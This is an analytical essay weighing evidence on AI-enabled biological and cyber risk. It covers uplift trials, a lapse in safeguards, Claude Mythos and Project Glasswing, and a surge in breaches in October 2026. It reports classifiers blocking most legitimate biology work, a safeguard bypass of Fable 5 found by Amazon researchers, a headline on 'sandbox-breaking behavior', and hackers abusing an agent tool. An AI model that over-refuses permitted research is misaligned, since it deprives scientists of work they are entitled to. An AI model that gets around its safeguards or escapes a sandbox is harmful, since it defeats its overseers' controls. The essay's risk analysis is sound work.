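OpenAI made a similar decision that July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by itself. It treated the product as "High" risk in biology, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the product could give such help. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August for the same reason. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's framework implies that biological or chemical attacks by non-state groups could become more likely and more frequent, a forecast with no rate or date.

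Anthropic has since become more definite. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold for concern, the ability to help create new kinds of weapon. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the higher threshold. The public can use only Fable, a version of the same model with strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

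Anthropic changed the higher threshold in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains. According to the *Risk Report*, Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company that rewords a threshold when its models are close to it makes its forecasts harder for outsiders to score.

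### Why sixty quiet years would be needed

Suppose that without AI there would be one serious biological attack every 20 years, and that AI doubles the rate to one every ten. Over two years, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 without AI's influence and 0.2 with it. The chance of seeing none is about 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is

e^(−0.2) / e^(−0.1) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

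Two quiet years should therefore lower a 30% belief in the doubling to about 28%. For the silence to count 20 to 1 against the doubling, the number of quiet years, t, has to satisfy

e^(−0.05t) = 1/20, so t = 20 × ln 20 ≈ 60 years

The rate of 0.05 in this formula is the difference between the two forecasts, so silence refutes a more dramatic forecast sooner.

| Rate without AI | Claimed effect of AI | Likelihood ratio after two quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
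|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in 5 years | Doubles it | 0.67 | 15 |
| One attack in 20 years | Doubles it | 0.90 | 60 |
| One attack in 20 years | Multiplies it by ten | 0.41 | 7 |
| One attack in 100 years | Doubles it | 0.98 | 300 |
| One attack in 100 years | Multiplies it by ten | 0.84 | 33 |

The absence of attacks so far should already have made anyone who predicted in 2024 that AI would soon cause one every two years much less confident. It is almost no evidence against the prediction that AI would double the risk of an attack.

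A single attack would also be weak evidence that AI had made attacks more likely. If attacks happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one in two years is about 10%, and if AI doubles that rate, the chance is 18%. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AI had doubled the rate would raise that to only about 45% after an attack. Investigators could learn much more by finding out whether the attacker had used AI and what it had contributed.

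These figures don't account for the years an attacker might need to prepare, or for safeguards that may have stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded, so the true likelihood ratio is even closer to 1.

### An uncertain base rate

The rate of one attack in 20 years is a guess. Three episodes stand out among modern biological attacks by people not acting for a government. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried several times to spread disease and is not known to have killed anyone that way. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died.

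There were three episodes between 1970 and 2025, or about one every 19 years. But only one, the Oregon attack, made more than 100 people ill, and none killed 100. If we count only the Oregon attack, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 10 years to one in 2,200 years. For attacks that kill at least 100 people, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 19 years. So one in 20 years is close to the highest rate of such attacks consistent with the record, and the wait for a 20-to-1 verdict could be centuries.

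Failed attempts are more common than successful attacks, but records of them are less complete because police may keep foiled plots secret. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used past attempts to estimate how often an attempt becomes an attack. They then used that estimate as a benchmark for plans that people wrote with AI.

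Sceptics conclude from Aum Shinrikyo's failures that the difficult part is practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. People who worry about AI reply that patient expert advice may be what the cult lacked.

### Eleven months with the filters off

An accident at Anthropic made it slightly easier to tell whether safeguards explain the absence of a disaster. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there, and that many of the firms that hired them did little screening.

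When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained material that could have been used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

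This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teamers. Anthropic thought that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access. If one of the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations was real misuse, there was at most an 8% chance that it was among the 30 that staff read.

The accident is even weaker evidence about the wider population. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.05, and there is a 95% chance that none of them would try.

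Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO, the cases include unnamed people who sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. Such attempts are precursors, and they make it harder to argue that nobody would ask for such help. They don't show how many of those people had the will or the means to carry out an attack.

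### Early trials of uplift

Researchers can measure uplift without waiting for an attack, much as the polyoma tests directly measured a danger of recombinant DNA. To do this, researchers compare how well people with AI and people with only the internet perform a task that resembles part of the process of making a biological weapon.

The first controlled trials are now mainly of historical interest. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned a fictional attack, some with AI and some without. Gupta and colleagues recount that experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). The study used models from the summer of 2023, and with 15 teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant. OpenAI ran a trial with 100 people around the same time and found that GPT-4 gave small gains in accuracy, which were not statistically significant.

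By 2025 the results were less uniform. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to the company's decision about Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials were often tiny, with as few as eight to ten participants.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

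The largest public laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus, but the virus used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

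Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

People who had AI did better on other measures, including four of the five tasks. On one of these, keeping cells alive, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). They also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps more often than the others did. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned comparison.

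Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help.

### Tests on screen and on paper

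Zhang and colleagues tested models of about the same generation on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. They recruited 57 novices, some of whom worked for up to 13 hours on one problem. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a little more than threefold, although the study's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate.

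Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More worryingly, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well could gain more than these novices did.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a larger study of planning. They recruited 527 non-experts, about 140 of them for biology, and had specialists grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. They found no material uplift in biology. To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an old one. A real but modest benefit could easily fail that test. The specialists judged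 the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans to be at expert level. Technical and operational specialists separately estimated the chance that such plans would cause mass casualties, and the lowest of their average estimates was 2.6%.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial comparing novices who used its model Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the data can't support that conclusion. The trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models was not significant. Even a precise comparison of two models would not show how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

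### How far the null results should lower the estimate

Only nine people finished the core tasks in the Massachusetts trial, so one way to weigh the result is to ask how nine finishers would divide between two groups of almost equal size. The chance that exactly four of them would come from the group with AI is

- if AI makes no difference: 25%
- if AI doubles the odds of finishing: 11%
- if AI triples them: 4%

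Someone who gave a doubling a 30% chance and no effect a 70% chance should lower the 30% to about 15%. If the choice were instead between a tripling and no effect, the 30% should fall to about 7%. These figures ignore the results on intermediate steps, which favoured AI, so belief in a doubling should fall somewhat less. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

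All this applies to the models of mid-2025. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that today's models double a novice's odds and, if they do, a one in four chance that the 2025 models already did. The trial should then lower the 30% only to about 27%. A null result becomes weaker evidence about a system as developers change it, just as a driverless car's miles without a crash do.

Newer models are clearly better at the parts of biology done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. Anthropic also asked teams of experts to work on demanding research problems with help from Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought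 that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. The exercise also relied on participants' own estimates of what they could have done without AI, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

Better scores on computer-based tests may not carry over to the laboratory. The 2025 models helped novices a great deal with computer problems but much less with physical work, and the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest practical help at most. The help today's models could give without safeguards is uncertain but probably larger. None of the trials measured how many people would use such help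 to kill.

### Whether to wait for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed it, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. In academia, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors similarly argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

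Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register models, assess their risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind of rule. But because the second kind produces information, they see a lack of evidence as a reason to adopt it.

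The sixty-year calculation supports part of their argument. Lofgren was right that nobody had observed such harm, but nobody would have expected to observe it by 2024 even if the warning was true. A government that waits to see an attack before it acts can't prevent the first one. The contractor accident also shows why reporting is useful, since outsiders learned of an eleven-month gap in the safeguards only when Anthropic published it.

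Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They show that five of Bommasani's co-authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies, which is a good reason to read the article carefully but does not refute it. They also cite the Challenger disaster as a warning against relying on past evidence, but NASA's evidence included burnt seals, and its managers should have taken it more seriously. Casper and colleagues admit that reporting rules impose some burden and could lead to stricter regulation, though they reply that stricter regulation would follow only if the information persuaded legislators.

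### What the critics are owed

A critic can accept the calculation and use it against the developers. If it would take sixty years without a disaster to count strongly against the forecast, nothing that happens in most people's working lives is likely to refute it. Anyone could make a prediction about any rare disaster that is equally hard to refute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, make the related complaint that there are no past data to calibrate forecasts of more general AI catastrophe.

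This objection is right about where the burden of proof lies. The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence against the forecast, but it is no evidence for it, so the case has to rest on uplift trials, attempted misuse and knowledge of what has stopped past attackers. That evidence currently justifies concern about what models can do, but not any particular estimate of the number of attacks.

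Critics can also point out that the precautions hinder scientists every day, while nobody can point to an attack that the safeguards prevented. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers blocked so much legitimate biology that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than the version before it, but still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to a weaker model.

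Developers who want others to accept the burden of safeguards should say in advance which test results would lead them to remove safeguards or add more. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have. A larger laboratory trial would also help. At the success rate seen in Massachusetts, researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would be expensive, but it would take months instead of decades, and researchers could repeat it when the models improve.

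## Claude Mythos: warnings of cyberattacks and the eight months that followed

Criminals and governments attack computer networks every day, so a forecast that AI will make attacks more common can be tested within months, while a forecast about biological weapons takes decades to test. Anthropic made such a forecast about cyberattacks in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. No obvious rise in attacks followed that spring, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. In October, most of the security firms in a Reuters survey saw breaches rise sharply. Neither the quiet spring nor the October rise is good evidence about Mythos itself, because the people Anthropic was worried about couldn't use it.

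### The warning of 7 April

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and that without safeguards, cyberattacks of all kinds could become much more frequent and destructive.

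The forecast had no date or number, and it was conditional. Anthropic said in May that hacking would become much cheaper and easier if somebody released a similar model without strong safeguards.

In the meantime, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Members were to use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

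Anthropic couldn't publish descriptions of most of the flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of the descriptions. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches the code. Wiblin thought this showed confidence, because Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't eventually show the flaws.

### Who could use the model

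On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported.

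| Period in 2026 | Who could use these models |
|---|---|
| 7 April to 8 June | Glasswing members only (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 to 12 June | The public (Fable 5) and a few Glasswing members (Mythos 5) |
| 12 to 30 June | Nobody at first, then some US organisations from 26 June (Mythos 5) |
| From 1 July | The public (Fable 5) and approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

The relevant exposure is use by people who want to attack someone. Until 9 June there was almost none, unless a Glasswing member misused the model or somebody stole access to it. Two months without a Mythos attack were therefore almost certain no matter how dangerous the model was, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

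Attackers could use Fable 5 from July, but only with its safeguards. If they did little harm with it, that would be evidence that Fable 5 was safe, but not that Mythos would have been safe without safeguards. The Amazon bypass was a precursor, though apparently a minor one. Anthropic found that weaker public models could identify the same flaws, and says its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

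### The case that the fears were overstated

On 20 May, six weeks after the announcement, Vicens reported for Reuters that many security professionals were calmer than governments. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that most attacks still involved no AI.

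These people knew how attacks work, so their judgment was better evidence than a quiet April. But they said only that access to a Mythos-level model would not immediately let criminals do things they couldn't do before. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected one remaining obstacle, the computing set-up needed to run such a model well, to disappear "pretty quickly".

In June, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* drew a much stronger conclusion, that Anthropic had followed the same routine of scare, hype and release as OpenAI had with GPT-2. His evidence was that two months had passed, the world had not ended, and a model supposedly too dangerous to release was now on sale. But Anthropic hadn't predicted a disaster within two months, and attackers had lacked access to the model.

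His complaint about the release is stronger. On 22 May, in its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch. Anthropic says government testers later judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But in June, few outsiders could check whether the safeguards had improved enough in those eighteen days.

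Anthropic also gains customers and investors when people believe its models are powerful, which is a reason to give its warnings a lower prior probability. This incentive doesn't change how likely a quiet spring was if the warning was true.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

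### GPT-5.5 and the missing catastrophe

Some sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so their argument did not depend on attackers having Mythos. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The sceptics reasoned that if the two models were equally capable, Mythos would probably not have caused one either.

In June, the research group Epoch AI examined this argument in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in a program. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's code.

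To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI also explained why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received in April. Several of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

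The best estimate is that Mythos Preview was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the intervals overlap, so the true gap could be small. That weakens the sceptics' argument, but the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is still evidence that a model slightly weaker than Mythos, with OpenAI's safeguards, does not cause one within weeks. Wiblin added that if the models were equal, people should worry more, because it would mean these abilities were spreading faster than expected.

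It is less clear how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

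Firefox is a better example for Anthropic. By Wiblin's rough estimate, its developers fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they had an earlier Claude model and a better system for directing it. In April, Mythos and that system together accounted for 271. The system clearly helped, but the monthly number rose about fourfold when Mythos replaced the earlier model.

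Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos's ability to develop exploits, which turn flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI found the clearest jump in this ability. In one comparison that Wiblin cites, the earlier Claude model produced two working Firefox exploits and Mythos produced 181.

Even so, nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat a good security team. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. Its test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results could not show how Mythos would do against a well-defended network. Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50%, and withdrew his April statement that it could break into almost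 any computer on Earth.

### How quickly belief should fall

Besides guardrails, stealthy breaches and slow-moving criminals, Wiblin had one more explanation for the lack of disasters. Mythos might be so far ahead of other models that nobody outside Glasswing had anything like it. If so, or if criminals were slow to change their methods, the harm would come later. How much a quiet month should lower someone's belief in the warnings then depends on how long a delay they expected.

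Suppose that in April someone gives a 60% probability to the claim that AI will soon cause a visible surge in cyberattacks. If the claim is true, they expect a median delay of six months, with the same chance of the surge starting in each month that it hasn't started yet. That chance is about 11% a month. The probability of still seeing no surge after t months is

2^(−t/6)

After one month this is 0.89. The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and 1.5 × 0.89 is 1.34, which is a probability of 57%. After seven months the chance of silence is 0.445, the odds are 0.67, and the probability is 40%. (For simplicity, this assumes that a surge would not happen at all if the claim were false.)

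| Delay expected if the claim is true | Belief after 1 quiet month | Belief after 7 quiet months |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 1 month | 43% | 1% |
| Median of 6 months | 57% | 40% |
| Median of 2 years | 59% | 55% |
| Median of 6 months, but nothing in the first 3 | 60% | 37% |

If nothing had happened by November, someone who expected trouble within weeks should have almost given up the claim, while someone who expected it to take two years should hardly have changed their mind. But the second person needed to say "two years" in April, because lengthening the delay after each quiet month keeps the evidence from counting against the claim.

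The last row is closest to the real situation, because attackers first had to get hold of a capable model. In this version the surge cannot start in the first three months, and after that the chance that it still hasn't started halves every three months. Belief stays at 60% until July and then falls faster than in the simple version. It was therefore reasonable to say in May that it was too early to tell, but it would not have been by December.

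### More flaws and more attacks

The quiet lasted less than seven months. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, or about one in 431.

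The low percentage is less reassuring than it looks because defenders who use AI to search their own software disclose many more flaws, so the percentage can fall even if attackers are exploiting more of them. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of harm. It rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Among flaws that Google rates as high risk, the monthly rate quadrupled.

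Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's developers have a fix. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports more than 20 in August 2026 alone. If these counts are comparable, the other seven months averaged about ten at most, so there was little increase until the summer. By this measure, the people who saw no surge in May were right.

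The increase in August was probably not due to chance. If zero-days were independent and still came at the 2025 rate, we would expect more than 20 in only about one month in 10,000. They are not fully independent, since one group can use several in the same campaign, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Google's researchers thought most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public. Attackers may be using AI to work out what a patch fixes and attack organisations that have not installed it. A case in October shows how little time defenders can have. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes a pair of decade-old flaws that researchers found with AI's help in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency had seen no one exploiting them. Five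 days later it listed them as under attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

### What security firms saw in October

Reuters (2026) asked 16 companies in cybersecurity, technology and insurance about October, which some in the industry now call "Black October". Most reported large increases in breaches, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%.

| Company | What it counted | Change in October |
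|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks, compared with a year earlier | Tripled |
| Cisco | Incidents, compared with its 2026 average | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Up 41%, with no rise in severe ones |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Up 27% |
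| Sophos | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Flat, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents, compared with a year earlier | Flat |

These firms sell protection against hackers, so they profit from alarm, and they did not all measure the same thing. Requests for help can also grow faster than breaches, because a company that one firm turns away will call another. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. News about attacks may also have led companies to look harder for breaches and find old ones. The size of the surge is therefore uncertain, but the increase itself is much harder to explain away, because so many firms with different clients saw one.

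There is stronger evidence that attacks became more common than that they became more destructive. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that minor intrusions were spiking while severe ones stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Hackers did steal $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but one severe incident is little evidence of a trend.

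*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which hackers reportedly used AI, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, a rise from 16% to 45%. The compilers warn that they can count only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Growing interest in AI hacking could easily have doubled the total, but it explains the rising percentage less well, unless journalists and security firms have also started to favour the most automated attacks.

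Reports of attacks on governments continued into December. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* notes that the British prime minister had blamed AI for a breach at the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government had reported AI attacks on its systems. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* also reports a breach at the CIA and other American intelligence agencies. The attackers apparently failed to reach the CIA's most critical information, and no personal data seems to have leaked from the British department.

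### Whether patching kept the spring quiet

Anthropic's warning led people to fix software, and those fixes may have prevented attacks. There are enough figures in this case to estimate the size of this prevention confound.

Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches by then, and that the figures came from only 33 organisations. If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7% of the flaws found.

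Suppose we would otherwise expect attackers to use these flaws in five visible attacks by the autumn, so that m is 5 and the chance of seeing none is 0.7%. If the patches removed a random 7% of the danger, m falls to 4.65 and the chance of seeing none rises only to 1%. But developers tend to fix the worst flaws first. If their patches removed half the danger, m is 2.5 and the chance is 8%. Patching alone is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of visible attacks. Withholding the model is a better one, since attackers without a comparable tool would not have found most of these flaws.

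Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has an even larger backlog. Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reviewed Anthropic's public record of what its models had found in this software. By 2 November, the record listed 37,966 possible flaws, most of them unverified, and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 of them since early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic attributes the slow pace to the time people need to validate the findings. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

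Garrity also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, or 0.45%. He took this as a sign that the talk of danger was exaggerated. But Google's figure for all flaws disclosed in 2026 was 0.23%, and at that rate attackers would have exploited about one of the 442. The flaws traced to Anthropic were therefore no less attractive to attackers than others, although Garrity and Google may count exploitation differently. Anthropic also normally waits for a patch before it publishes a flaw, so prevention had the best chance of working for the published flaws, and few attacks on them would be likely whether or not the warning was right.

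The best evidence that somebody prevented harm in the spring is a single case. In May Google announced that it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, the first such exploit it had seen. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thought its discovery may have prevented that. Nine days later Reuters reported that the fears looked overstated, though Vicens mentioned the case in the article. The exploit was a precursor, like the damaged seals on the shuttle, and it deserved more weight than the number of quiet weeks.

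In November, outages hit Microsoft's services, banks and American air traffic control. TechRadar reports that they were more likely caused by organisations rushing out security updates to stay ahead of attackers than by the AI attacks many people blamed. Anyone counting the harm from AI hacking would have to decide whether to include such outages.

### Freely available tools

The experts who spoke to Reuters blamed freely available agent tools, not Mythos, for what happened in October. These tools let an AI model carry out a long series of steps with little human help. The best known is ARTEX. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that ARTEX works with any capable model, that its developers published it in July for security testing, and that hackers were abusing it within weeks.

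The code-sharing site GitHub later removed ARTEX, but the tool kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers, so the count measures the tool's spread rather than the number of people using it for attacks.

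The dates fit Wiblin's suggestion that criminals were slow to change. Capable models were available in the spring, but attacks surged only after someone published a convenient way to use them. After GPT-2, misuse of language models likewise spread once companies built simple interfaces.

### What the surge supports

The person who began with a 60% belief that AI would soon cause a visible surge in attacks is down to 43% at the start of October, after six quiet months. If a surge like October's was five times as likely that month under a true claim as under a false one, their belief should rise to 79%.

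A likelihood ratio of five may be too high, because attacks were increasing anyway. Beek said they had climbed all year, and ITPro cites a 34% rise in the exploitation of software flaws the year before. If October's surge was only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, belief returns to 60%, where it started. The ratio should be well above two if the experts are right about the agent tools. The main reason to think they are right is investigators' evidence of what attackers used. Either way, the person was not wrong to become less confident over the summer.

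A narrower claim is that Mythos would have caused severe harm if Anthropic had released it without safeguards in April. The October surge is only indirect evidence for this. If hackers could do so much with other models and a free tool, they could probably have done more with a stronger model that had no safeguards. But if those other models were enough to cause the surge, withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic's announcement implied.

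ITPro quotes Anthropic's April forecast and concludes that AI companies expected this. Anthropic deserves some credit for predicting, about six months ahead, that dangerous hacking abilities would soon spread to careless or hostile users. But its phrase "not long" could have meant a year or two, and TechRadar points out that people had been predicting AI-assisted hacking since 2022. Anthropic also emphasised the spread of models as capable as Mythos, while the October reports emphasise better tools for using models that attackers could already get.

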